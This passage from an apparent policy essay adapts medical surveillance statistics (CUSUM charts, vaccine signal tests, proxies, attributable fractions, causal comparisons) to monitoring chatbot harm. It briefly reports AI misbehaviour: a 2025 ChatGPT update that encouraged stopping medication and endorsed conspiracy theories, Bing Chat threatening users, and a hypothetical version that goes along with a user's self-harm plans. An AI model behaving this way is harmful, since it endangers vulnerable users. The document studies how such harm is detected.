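Two British scandals became standard test cases for these methods: the high death rate in children's heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary, and the case of Harold Shipman, a general practitioner who murdered more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (2001) included both among its examples of what medicine could learn from industrial control charts.

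*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the sequential test to records of heart surgery on babies at Bristol from 1984 to 1995. The test could have raised an alarm once the national heart surgery register for 1991 came out. For Shipman, the alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. I think this twelve-year gap is the most useful result for an AI regulator, because it came from the choice of data and baseline rather than from the test.

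An alarm at the earlier date would have saved many lives. In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) describe how Shipman killed his 65th known victim in January 1986, just after a chart could have signalled. He killed at least 150 more people before his arrest in 1998. But the alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody was collecting death rates for individual doctors.

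A chart would also have flagged innocent doctors. The public inquiry into Shipman commissioned a trial of CUSUM charts on 1,009 general practitioners, using data from 1993 to 1999. Twelve crossed the alarm level, including Shipman. The other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. They were flagged even though the researchers had allowed for overdispersion and for testing many doctors at once. At the same rate, about 290 innocent doctors would have come under suspicion among the roughly 27,000 general practitioners in England and Wales.

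Spiegelhalter and Best still thought such monitoring feasible as a screening tool that leads to a cautious investigation. I agree, but only if an alarm stays confidential until someone has checked for an innocent explanation. A doctor might have many patients in a care home, for example, and a chatbot company might have a contract with a mental health charity.

### Vaccines and new medicines

When a new vaccine comes out, people can receive millions of doses in a few weeks, and nobody knows how large an excess to look for. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several healthcare organisations, compares observed with expected cases of a condition as doses accumulate. The expected count is the number of doses multiplied by the background risk of the condition over a fixed period after vaccination, such as six weeks.

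One method it has used, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, doesn't specify a doubling in advance. It uses whichever excess fits the data best, so when O is greater than E the score is

score = O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

The analysts also decide in advance when to stop. If they will stop at 10 expected cases, an alarm level of about 3.5 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, even if they check the data after every case. They would raise an alarm at 5 cases when 1 was expected, or at 20 when 10 were expected. A single test at 10 expected cases would need only 16 cases to raise an alarm, so being able to stop early leaves the analysts with somewhat less power at the end.

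For medicines already on the market, British regulators also rely on doctors and patients to report suspected reactions. Deborah Ashby, another contributor to the discussion of Spiegelhalter and colleagues' paper, described monthly charts of reaction rates estimated with shrinkage. These voluntary reports, like news stories about AI, miss an unknown share of cases.

A chatbot company that releases a new model gradually could copy the vaccine method by treating each user's first month on the model as a dose. Few AI products have a plan for monitoring harm after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper proposes testing first whether the patients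 or data have changed, and then whether accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed amount. The proposal covers tools that predict or diagnose, not chatbots. The second test also requires correct answers to compare with the tool's output, and these often arrive late or not at all.

### What to do with the chart when the model changes

A CUSUM adds up evidence about one product, so when the deployer releases a new model version, the regulator has to decide whether to restart the chart at zero, carry the old value over, or discount it, for instance by half.

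Suppose B's chart stands at 4, with an alarm level of 5, when the company releases a new version. Any alarm after the release would be false if the new version brings the rate down to the baseline, but the alarm should come quickly if the rate is still double the baseline.

| Treatment of the old value | Chart starts at | Chance of a false alarm before the chart returns to zero, if the harm is fixed | Average delay, if the rate is still doubled |
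|---|---|---|---|
| Carry over | 4 | 29% | 1.0 month |
| Halve | 2 | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Restart | 0 | none | 3.3 months |

Halving looks like a good compromise for a single change, but a company that releases a new version every month could use restarts or discounts to stay below the alarm level. The regulator could limit discounts to changes that plausibly affect the harm in question. It could also keep one continuous chart for the company, to show whether users keep coming to harm across versions, and start a separate chart for each major version, though this would produce more false alarms.

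Steiner and colleagues would reset a chart to zero after a deliberate change in surgical practice, to see whether the change worked. The same rule is riskier for AI because a software company can change its methods more often than a surgical team can.

Updating the baseline with each version is more dangerous than restarting the chart. If each of ten versions is 7% more harmful than the last, the total rise is 97%, but comparing each version with the previous one would almost never detect it. A new baseline can also be unfair to the company if it comes from a short, lucky period. The English government set each hospital trust's MRSA targets from its count in a single year. Taunton and Somerset had 23 cases in its baseline year, compared with 37 the year before and 40, 41 and 38 in the next three years, so it missed its targets. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend averaging several periods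 or shrinking the baseline toward the overall average.

### From a data check to a restriction

An alarm is a reason to investigate, starting with the data, as *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* also advises. For a chatbot company, that means checking for duplicate incidents, a changed definition, missing user-years or a new method of estimating ages.

HQIP sets out what should follow, with a deadline for each step. The auditors have 10 working days to check their analysis and 5 to notify the provider's lead clinician, who has 25 to find errors or offer an explanation. The auditors then have 20 days to review the reply and 5 to confirm the result with the chief executive. At the alarm level, they also inform the regulator, and the chief executive has 10 days to confirm that a local investigation will take place, with independent assurance. The auditors eventually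 publish results that name the provider. The regulator doesn't usually intervene if the provider responds properly.

Many alarms are dropped early in such a process. Between August 2007 and July 2008, England's surveillance programme produced 85 mortality alerts, and the regulator pursued 42 of them with the trust concerned. In 2009–2010, about 30% of the alerts it handled led to an improvement plan.

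Providers can also use the explanation stage to delay an investigation. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust had been triggering alerts since mid-2007, and *National hospital mortality surveillance system* calls the monthly alerts from Imperial College London critical in detecting its problems. The trust repeatedly blamed the way it recorded diagnoses, and a formal investigation didn't begin until March 2008. A regulator should therefore have someone independent read the cases if a second alarm follows the first explanation.

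A fall in incidents after a warning letter is weak evidence that the letter worked, because alerts follow unusually bad periods and some improvement would occur anyway. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* found that the relative risk of death fell by 38% in the month after an alert from Imperial College London, probably before most hospitals could have changed much. It also estimated that chance could have triggered one alert in five.

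HQIP's deadlines add up to 75 working days, or fifteen weeks, and its guidance is meant for periodic audits, not continuous monitoring. A chatbot company could replace its model before such a review finished. But software allows temporary measures that hospitals don't have. The regulator could ask the company to pause a release after the data check, or to return users to the previous version if that version had a better record. If an independent review of the cases then supported the alarm, the regulator could restrict the product further, for example by barring minors, and suspend it if the chart kept rising. Pausing a release for two weeks is much easier to undo than suspending a surgeon, so a regulator can reasonably do it on weaker evidence.

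## Using proxies when the harm is too rare to count

Suppose one in twenty of the incidents expected at Deployer A, the invented chatbot company, is a death. Its expected number of deaths is then 0.1 a year, and a one-year test would have about a 2% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A regulator who cares most about deaths therefore has to pool more data or count something more common.

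| What the regulator counts | Expected count | Power to detect a doubling of that count | What the regulator has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's deaths in one year | 0.1 | 2% | Nothing extra |
| A's deaths over ten years | 1 | 14% | A's product and users stay much the same |
| One year's deaths at ten companies like A | 1 | 14% | The companies are about equally dangerous |
| All of A's incidents, fatal or not | 2 | 21% | Deaths rise and fall with other incidents |
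| Self-harm that needs no hospital treatment | 10 | 84% | There is always one death per 100 such cases |
| Near misses, such as a crisis that a friend interrupts | 40 | over 99% | Near misses turn fatal at a steady rate, and someone records them |
| Harmful replies in 4,000 audited conversations, if 1% is normal | 40 | over 99% | Harmful replies lead to deaths at a steady rate |

The audit is the only option that lets the regulator choose the expected count. The regulator can double it by reading twice as many conversations, without waiting for anyone else to be harmed.

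### Pooling and composite outcomes

Pooling can reduce power if the harm is concentrated in one year or one company. Suppose A's incident rate doubles in the last of five years. The baseline predicts a total of 10 incidents and A's expected total is 12, so A has a 16% chance of reaching the threshold of 16. A test of the last year alone has a 21% chance of flagging A. Likewise, if one of ten companies like A doubles its rate, a test of their combined count detects it about 9% of the time.

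Measuring a broader outcome can help more than collecting extra data. As Gurusamy and colleagues' figures for pancreatic surgeons showed, complications can reveal much smaller differences than deaths can. In *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery*, de Graaff, Hendriks and colleagues (2024) calculated that a Dutch hospital with 40 major pancreas operations, the minimum for two years, would stand out if its complication rate were 1.6 times the average. Even after 200 operations, its death rate would have to be about 2.6 times the average to stand out.

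The most common part of a composite outcome can dominate it. *Evaluation of hospital outcomes* combined deaths (3% of patients), readmissions (8%) and long stays (21%) at 26 hospitals. The composite had a correlation of 0.98 with long stays and 0.78 with deaths, and no significant correlation with readmissions. A chatbot composite of deaths and complaints would mostly measure complaints. De Graaff and colleagues recommend publishing the components as well as the composite.

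Weighting by severity brings back the problem of rare events. If a death counts as much as 100 of A's milder cases, the expected score is 20, but its standard deviation is about 32, and nearly all of that comes from chance variation in the number of deaths.

### When the ratio between mild and severe harm changes

In the table, self-harm that needs no hospital treatment is 100 times as common as death. A regulator who counts it can estimate deaths as

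expected deaths = milder cases × deaths per milder case

If A has 20 milder cases in a year and the baseline predicts 10, then at 0.01 deaths per milder case the estimate is 0.2 deaths a year, compared with 0.1 for the baseline. The regulator has found a probable excess of one death every ten years, perhaps before anyone has died.

Now suppose A releases a version that sends mildly distressed users to a crisis line but more often goes along with a determined user's plans. Milder cases fall to 5 a year, and deaths per milder case rise from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100. Expected deaths are again 0.2 a year (5 × 0.04), twice the baseline. But the O/E ratio for milder cases is 0.5, so the new version appears to have halved the harm.

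The regulator would need decades of data on A's own deaths to discover the mistake. For an 80% chance of detecting that the ratio had quadrupled, it would need about 170 milder cases, or 34 years of data at the new rate. The regulator therefore has to estimate the ratio from a larger group of companies and assume that it also holds at A.

Herbert Heinrich, an early writer on industrial safety, proposed in the 1930s a fixed ratio of 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries to every major injury. Safety managers still use his "safety triangle", although his original data are no longer available and critics dispute that minor and fatal accidents have the same causes. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested the idea on more than 25,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines with more low-severity incidents in one year were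 more likely to have a death the next. More severe incidents were stronger predictors only under some ways of grouping injuries by severity. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths the following year.

Among major US airlines, however, those with more nonfatal events had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger death. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared airlines' rates of nonfatal events with their passengers' risk of death from 1990 to early 1996. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents.

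Those correlations are weak evidence against the proxy, because fatal crashes were so rare that the death rates were mostly noise. USAir's passengers had about a fifth of the risk of death of other large carriers' passengers in one decade, and about five times their risk in the next. Even a perfect measure of safety could have correlated badly with such figures. A longer trend is more worrying, because reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s while the risk of death fell to a third, which changed the ratio between them about sixfold. Better reporting may explain part of that change, but a rise in reporting would mislead a regulator who relied on the proxy as badly as a real rise in incidents would.

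### How well process measures predicted hospital deaths

Hospitals are a good test of proxies because Medicare has records of both the proxy and the deaths. The proxy is a process measure, which records whether staff followed guidelines, such as giving aspirin to a patient with a heart attack. The chatbot equivalent might be how often the product shows a crisis-line number when it should.

*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley, Herrin and colleagues, 2006) compared publicly reported process measures for heart-attack care with death rates at 962 hospitals. Together the measures explained 6.0% of the variation in 30-day mortality, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. If both scores follow bell curves, the fifth of hospitals with the worst process scores would include about 30% of the hospitals in the worst fifth for deaths, compared with 20% for a fifth chosen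 at random.

*Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (2006) covers 3,657 hospitals and ten measures. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile on process measures had a 30-day death rate 0.6 percentage points lower than those at the 25th. For pneumonia, the difference was 0.1 points. A more favourable study, in the Commonwealth Fund's *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (2007), found that high-scoring hospitals had 7% to 15% lower odds of death for three conditions. The two results are closer than they look, because at a death rate of 16%, about the national figure for heart attacks, 7% lower odds means roughly one fewer death per 100 patients, compared with 0.6 in the first study.

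Other measures have a mixed record. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* reviewed 51 relationships between care processes and adjusted mortality. Better care was associated with lower mortality in 51%, higher mortality in 18%, and neither in 31%. Some of this inconsistency must come from the death rates, which also reflect chance and unrecorded illness.

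In France, Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital quality measures*, found that two of five indicators were associated with lower mortality: the completeness of anaesthetic records and whether staff recorded a patient's weight within two days of admission. Recording weight was more strongly associated with lower mortality than discharging heart-attack patients with the four recommended drugs.

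Weighing patients probably saves few lives by itself. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) explain that a measured activity may be associated with better outcomes because it improves care directly or because it is a sign of good care that nobody measures. If weighing is only a sign of a careful hospital, ordering every hospital to weigh its patients would destroy its value as a proxy and save almost nobody. A regulator who requires crisis-line prompts could have the same problem.

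### Testing the proxies for AI

Audits of harmful replies offer the most statistical power, but auditors have to sample real conversations rather than tests designed to provoke bad replies. Few conversations concern self-harm (OpenAI found signs of suicidal planning in about 0.15% of weekly users), so a random sample of all traffic would contain hardly any. Auditors can use a classifier to find relevant conversations, as long as they also read a random sample of those it did not flag.

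*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a standard way to score AI advice to professionals in fields such as medicine and finance. A language model grades whether the advice follows the applicable policy and whether evidence supports the reasons given. The two grades diverged in 51% of the outputs in a small trial, so an audit's result could depend heavily on which one the auditor uses. The grader gave the same scores when run again, which shows only that it is consistent. The paper does not test whether low scores go with worse outcomes, leaving that to future work.

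For chatbots, researchers could run that test by following consenting users and checking whether those who received harmful replies later had more incidents than users with similar histories who received none. A regulator could also compare incident rates between versions of a chatbot. By one estimate, ChatGPT's rate of undesired replies in difficult conversations fell from about 60% to 8% in late 2025. If such replies cause much of the harm, incidents per relevant conversation should have fallen too.

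Low-severity crashes have a more obvious physical link to serious ones, but using them as a proxy would have made Waymo look more dangerous than it was. Through June 2026, its driverless cars had 18% as many injury crashes as the human benchmark predicted. If serious-injury crashes had fallen by the same proportion, Waymo would have had about 10, but it had 3. Chance alone would produce 3 or fewer less than 1% of the time. The most likely reason for the gap is that nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, which tend to be milder. The same proxy would make a fleet look safer than it was if the fleet had few minor crashes but occasionally failed at high speed.

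To validate minor crashes as a proxy, researchers would have to check whether cities, operators or software versions with more minor crashes later have more serious ones, as Yorio and Moore did for mines. Nobody can do that yet, because the one company that publishes its mileage has had only 3 serious crashes. Until then, weighting each crash by the speed of impact seems safer than counting every contact.

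Reports from users can reveal harms that nobody thought to define in advance. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone affected by an AI system should be able to report a bad experience, and that an administrator should combine the reports and act on patterns. The proposal is based on the American reporting system for vaccine side effects, in which one report means little but an unusual number for one vaccine starts an investigation. Analysis of these vaccine reports helped show that the extra risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

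Complaints on social media already expose some faults in AI systems, but not reliably. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after users began to complain that it encouraged people to stop taking medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected many people and was easy to show in an amusing post. Posts about a fault that harms a few isolated users would spread less.

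The main assumption is that people with the same experience are about equally likely to report it, or that the regulator knows how unequal they are. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users write in Spanish and they send half of the reports, so each reports four times as often as other users on average. If they are at most twice as likely to report the same experience, they have at least twice as many bad experiences per person. If they could be four times as likely, the reports are no evidence of extra harm.

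A regulator could measure what share of bad experiences get reported by surveying a random sample of users and checking whether those who had bad experiences reported them. The survey would still miss users who have died, and delusional users may not think anything is wrong, so relatives also need a way to report.

### Harms that have never happened

Some AI harms, such as a chatbot giving decisive help with a mass-casualty attack, may never have happened. Profiling can then provide only an upper bound on their rate. After one year without an event, the 95% bound is about three events a year, however many people use the system. With 800 million users, that is less than 4 per billion user-years, but it still allows three attacks a year. If society would tolerate one attack in a thousand years, the bound is 3,000 times too high, and lowering it enough would take 3,000 years without an attack.

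*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight. Counting all 24 earlier flights by the shuttle fleet lowers that upper limit only to about 12%.

Audits can narrow part of the estimate. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask a chatbot for help with such an attack, and auditors make 1,000 similar requests and never get useful help. The success rate is then probably below 0.3%, so at most about 30 people a year get help. No data exist on how many of them would carry out an attack, so that part of the estimate remains a matter of judgement.

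### Whether to wait for evidence of marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk here means excess harm with older software as the baseline. He complained that the debate still rested on research questions and hypotheticals.

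Casper and colleagues reply that such a high bar can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much easier to study than others. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Waiting for evidence therefore makes risks more likely to go unaddressed when companies don't disclose them or researchers can't easily measure them.

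They separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. Limited evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt reporting duties now. They answer the objection that such duties would lead to heavier regulation by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

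Some advocates of evidence-based policy may agree. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which Casper and colleagues criticise as vague, reserves its high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", and a duty to report user numbers is hardly that committal.

Casper and colleagues have the better argument on reporting duties. If A's death rate doubled, a one-year test would miss it 98% of the time, so we could infer almost nothing about A's safety from a lack of evidence. And no one can estimate marginal risk without the exposure figures that companies now keep private. Casado's standard is more reasonable for a costly ban on a product whose harms are common enough to count. Better incident reports won't settle the matter for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the count will stay at zero until the first one occurs.

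## From a statistical excess to a cause

Deployer B, the larger of the two invented chatbot companies, has 60 more incidents a year than the baseline predicts. Its chatbot may have caused this excess, but a high O/E ratio can also come from chance, unmeasured risks among the users, faulty records or a wrong baseline.

| Other explanation | What would have to be true for it to account for B's whole excess |
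|---|---|
| Chance | B had a year that a harmless company would have less than once in a hundred trillion |
| Unmeasured risk | 29% of B's users have been through a mental health crisis, against 5% of people in general, and a crisis makes harm ten times as likely |
| Incident records | 60 of the 100 incidents are duplicates or don't fit the definition |
| Exposure records | B had 1 million user-years, not 400,000 |
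| Better detection | B finds all of its incidents, and the source of the baseline finds 40% |
| Wrong baseline | The true rates without the chatbot are two and a half times the assumed ones |

None of these errors is likely on its own, but their effects multiply. Suppose B's users are 36% more vulnerable than the risk model assumes, B finds a 36% larger share of incidents than the source of the baseline does, and the true baseline rates are 36% higher than assumed. B would then have a ratio of 2.5 without harming anyone. Chance alone could explain deployer A's excess.

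An apparent excess may also come from faults in other organizations' records. Mohammed and Stevens describe an analysis of children's heart surgery in England in which Oxford's hospitals appeared to have too many deaths. The national database was missing cases, and Oxford may have stood out partly because its own data were good. Normand and Shahian consider the quality of the data more important than the choice of statistical model. At one Texas hospital, insurance claims and an audited clinical database gave different counts of bypass operations, and the claims data significantly overstated the death rate. Queensland's health service therefore checks the data first and reviews the quality of care only if those checks don't explain a high death rate.

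### Preventable deaths and hospital ratios

A hospital's ratio counts every death, including the many that nobody could have prevented. Girling and colleagues built a mathematical model of how much this matters. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* cites their main finding that the ratio is a poor guide to preventable deaths if fewer than 15% of deaths are preventable.

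The central case assumes that 6% of hospital deaths are preventable and that the standard deviation of the preventable death rate across hospitals is 40% of its average. Preventable deaths alone would then give hospitals' overall death rates a standard deviation of about 0.06 × 0.4 = 2.4% of their average. The actual standard deviation of the overall rates is 20% of their average, and risk adjustment explains 80% of the variance, which leaves a standard deviation of 20% × √0.2 ≈ 8.9%. Preventable deaths can therefore account for at most (2.4 / 8.9)² ≈ 7% of the variance in the risk-adjusted ratios. If a regulator flagged the 2.5% of hospitals with the highest ratios, at most 9% of them would be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths.

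On the same assumptions, a hospital with three times the usual number of preventable deaths would have a ratio of only 0.94 + 3 × 0.06 = 1.12. Many hospitals could reach that ratio by admitting patients who are slightly sicker than their records show.

*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether hospitals with higher mortality ratios had a larger share of avoidable deaths. Sixty-seven doctors read the records of 3,400 patients who had died at 34 English hospital trusts, 100 from each, and judged 123 of the deaths (3.6%) more likely than not to have been avoidable. The avoidable share at a trust with a mortality ratio of 115, where 100 is the expected level, was only 0.3 percentage points higher than at a trust with a ratio of 105 (interval −0.2 to 0.7).

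If all the extra deaths at the trust with the higher ratio had been avoidable, its share of avoidable deaths would have been about 8 points higher. The observed difference implies that about 7% of the extra deaths were avoidable, or about 12% at the top of the interval.

The doctors' judgements were unreliable. When two of them read the same record, their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.45. Hogan and colleagues say that high reliability would require at least five reviewers per record. The doctors could also have looked up a trust's ratio, but that would probably have strengthened the association.

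Case reviews are no better for ranking hospitals, because the number of cases per hospital is again too small. The British government planned to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. Spread over England's 141 acute trusts, that is about 14 deaths each, of which about 0.5 would be avoidable. In *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) called the plan unsuitable for classifying hospitals' performance.

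### The ratio as a screening tool

Defenders of hospital ratios answer that a high ratio is a reason to investigate a hospital, not a final judgment on it. The model partly supports this view. If 9% of flagged hospitals are among the worst 2.5%, a flagged hospital is more than three times as likely to be in that group as one picked at random. Normand and Shahian also report that visits to American veterans' hospitals revealed differences in surgical care that matched the hospitals' adjusted rates of death and complications.

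Hogan and colleagues don't accept even this use of a hospital-wide ratio until someone shows that it works as a "smoke alarm". They do see value in ratios for groups such as intensive care patients, where deaths are frequent and clinical records are good.

The defence is much stronger for a ratio of 2.5 than for one of 1.15. Using the model's figures, a hospital would need 26 times the usual number of preventable deaths to reach 2.5. A ratio that high therefore points to either a terrible failure or a serious error in the data, and a regulator would want to know about either one.

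### The attributable fraction in court

The attributable fraction is the excess as a share of all the observed incidents. For a ratio R,

attributable fraction = (O − E) / O = 1 − 1/R

| | Ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer A, raw | 2.5 | 60% |
| Deployer A, after shrinkage | 1.23 | 19% |
| Deployer B, raw | 2.5 | 60% |
| Deployer B, after shrinkage | 2.17 | 54% |
| Deployer B, minors only, raw | 3.5 | 71% |
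| Deployer B, adults only, raw | 1.0 | 0% |

In American civil cases, a plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the scientific evidence manual for US judges, explains how some courts express this standard as a number. If an exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, the attributable fraction is above 50%, so these courts let a jury find that the exposure probably caused a particular plaintiff's illness. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer* quotes an early example, *Cook v. United States* (1982), in which a federal court applied this reasoning to people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination.

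Courts disagree about whether a ratio of 2 is required or only a starting point. The law firm Dechert dates a new edition of the manual to December 2025, and Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* reports that much of the epidemiology chapter carries over from the previous edition.

On the raw ratios, people harmed at either company would pass the test. After shrinkage, only those at B would, and even there the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 80%. Green and colleagues add that the ratio can't be applied to an individual until someone has established that the exposure causes the harm, and that the plaintiff must resemble the people in the data. The second condition matters at B because the family of a 15-year-old could cite a fraction of 71%, while an adult user could cite no excess.

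The threshold can also make total compensation disproportionate to the excess. With a ratio of 2.5, B might have to compensate all 100 victims even though only 60 of the incidents are excess. With a ratio of 1.9, it might owe nothing, although 47% of its incidents would be excess. A regulator can avoid this by basing a penalty on the excess.

### Which incidents did the chatbot cause?

No calculation can pick out the 60 excess incidents from B's 100. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) defines a causal effect in one person as a difference between their outcome with an exposure and the outcome they would have had without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers can normally estimate only an average effect over many people. Höfler mentions one exception, a bullet that an expert can match to a particular gun. A conversation log may sometimes be almost as strong as evidence,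 for instance if the user followed instructions the chatbot had given, but it can't prove that the user wouldn't have found the same instructions elsewhere.

The excess of 60 is the number of incidents the chatbot caused minus the number it prevented, so the chatbot may have caused more than 60. If it prevented all 40 of the expected incidents, it caused all 100 that occurred. So if the baseline is right, the chatbot caused between 60% and 100% of the incidents, and the attributable fraction is only the lower limit.

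The fraction can also be too low when a system hastens harm. Suppose that 20 of the 40 users who would have been harmed during the year anyway were harmed months earlier because of the chatbot. The chatbot then caused 80 of the 100 incidents to happen when they did, but the yearly excess is still 60. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes these two quantities by using different denominators. Dividing 100 by the 20 users who would have been harmed at the same time anyway gives a ratio of 5 and a fraction of 80%. Dividing by all 40 who would have been harmed by the end of the year gives the usual ratio of 2.5 and fraction of 60%.

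*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* reduces the problem to one exposed person who dies during a study and would otherwise have died later in the same study. The exposure caused the early death, yet the final count is the same either way, so a fraction calculated from it would be zero. For deaths, a longer study makes this worse, because everyone dies eventually. (A defendant who only hastened a harm may owe less in damages, but a regulator would hardly ignore a product that brought deaths forward by years.)

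### The model or the deployer

Even if B's chatbot caused the excess, the fault could lie in the underlying model or in what B built around it, such as its age checks, its instructions to the model and its crisis prompts. A regulator can separate the two only if some companies share a model or use more than one. In the table below, B splits its use equally between two models, X and Y. Companies C and D, also invented, each use one model.

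| O/E ratio | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer B | 3.0 (60 incidents, 20 expected) | 2.0 (40 incidents, 20 expected) |
| Company C | 1.5 | not used |
| Company D | not used | 1.0 |

B runs both models, and its ratio is 1.5 times as high with X as with Y. B's ratio is twice C's on X and twice D's on Y. C and D are therefore equally good deployers, and C looks worse than D only because it runs X.

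This calculation assumes that each ratio is a model effect multiplied by a deployer effect. It fails if B gives model X to riskier users, for example by using it for everyone on the free plan, or if a model is dangerous only in combination with one company's persona or instructions. The estimate is also imprecise. With 60 and 40 incidents, the 95% interval for the ratio between the models runs from about 1.0 to 2.2.

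If B stopped using Y, D would share no model with the other two companies. D's better record could then come from its model or from its own work, and we could not tell which, however many more incidents of the same kind we recorded. The same is true of any company that is the only user of its model.

### Comparisons that exclude more explanations

Assigning versions at random is the most reliable way to exclude unmeasured differences between users. B could give a new version to a random half of its users and leave the rest on the old one. The two groups of users would differ only by chance, even in ways that nobody recorded, and B would detect incidents equally well in both if it looked for them in the same way. If the new version halved the rate, B would have about 50 incidents in one group and 25 in the other after a year, which gives about an 80% chance of a significant result. A has too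 few incidents for this and would have to compare something more common, such as harmful replies.

A trial like this compares two versions of the chatbot. To compare the chatbot with no chatbot, a company would have to make a random share of applicants wait, which is practical mainly at launch.

When a company switches every user on the same day, the regulator can compare incidents before and after the switch. School holidays or a news story could change the rate at the same time, so it helps to compare the change with that at companies that did not switch. If B's incidents fall from 50 to 30 between two half-years while a similar group of rivals falls from 50 to 40, B's rate has fallen to 0.6 of its old level and theirs to 0.8. The switch appears to have cut incidents by 25% (0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75). But the interval for that 0.75 runs from about 0.4 to 1.4, so even B has too few incidents to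 show whether the switch reduced them.

Users can also serve as their own controls. Suppose 40 people each had one incident in a year and each used the chatbot for three months of it. If the chatbot made no difference, about 10 of the incidents would fall in those months. If 20 did, the rate would be three times as high during use as at other times. This comparison rules out every constant difference between people, such as sex or an old diagnosis, as an explanation, but people may still turn to a chatbot because a crisis has begun. It also works badly for deaths, because someone who has died can't have a later period of use to compare.

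Another method is to compare people on either side of a fixed cut-off. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes an algorithm at Stanford Hospital that alerts a patient's nurse and doctor when a risk score reaches 65. Patients who score 64 and 66 should be nearly alike apart from the alert. If a chatbot shows a crisis line whenever a classifier's score passes some level, a regulator could compare users just above and just below that level.

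Finally, a regulator can look at outcomes the system could not have affected. If B's users also have 2.5 times the expected number of appendicitis cases, B has probably undercounted its users. A better check for unmeasured vulnerability is how often these users came to harm in the year before they signed up. If their rate was already 2.5 times the baseline, the chatbot probably didn't cause the excess.

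### An early-warning algorithm at 19 hospitals

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care group, used a staggered release to test an algorithm in its hospitals in Northern California. Every hour, the algorithm estimates the risk that, within the next 12 hours, a patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. When the risk reaches 8%, it alerts nurses who work remotely. They check the patient's records and contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor.

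After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the system at the other 19 between August 2016 and January 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) compared hospitals that had the system with those that did not yet have it. The three hospitals where the most outcomes were expected went first, in random order. Kaiser chose the order of the remaining 16 for practical and geographical reasons, so most of the rollout was not random.

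The researchers calculated the risk score retrospectively for patients at every hospital, so they could compare patients who set off an alert with patients who would have set one off if the system had been running. In the first group, 15.8% died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% in the second.

Those figures give a raw ratio of 0.77. But patients with the system came later in the study on average, and death rates might have been falling anyway. The main analysis adjusted for fixed differences between hospitals, the trend over time and how ill the patients were. The adjusted relative risk of death was 0.84, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.90. That amounts to about 520 fewer deaths a year, so the excess harm was negative.

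Patients who never reached the alert level provide a check on this result, since no alert sent a nurse to them. Their relative risk of death was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02), which is evidence against a general improvement at the hospitals. However, their admissions to intensive care fell by 6%, a small but statistically significant change that is hard to attribute to the alerts. Escobar also found no clear change in treatment to account for the lower death rate, and could not rule out "broad institutional cultural change".

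The analysis may have made the system look slightly better than it was, because it counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. Every hospital already had the system in the last six weeks of the study, so any deaths missed at the end would have been in the alert group.

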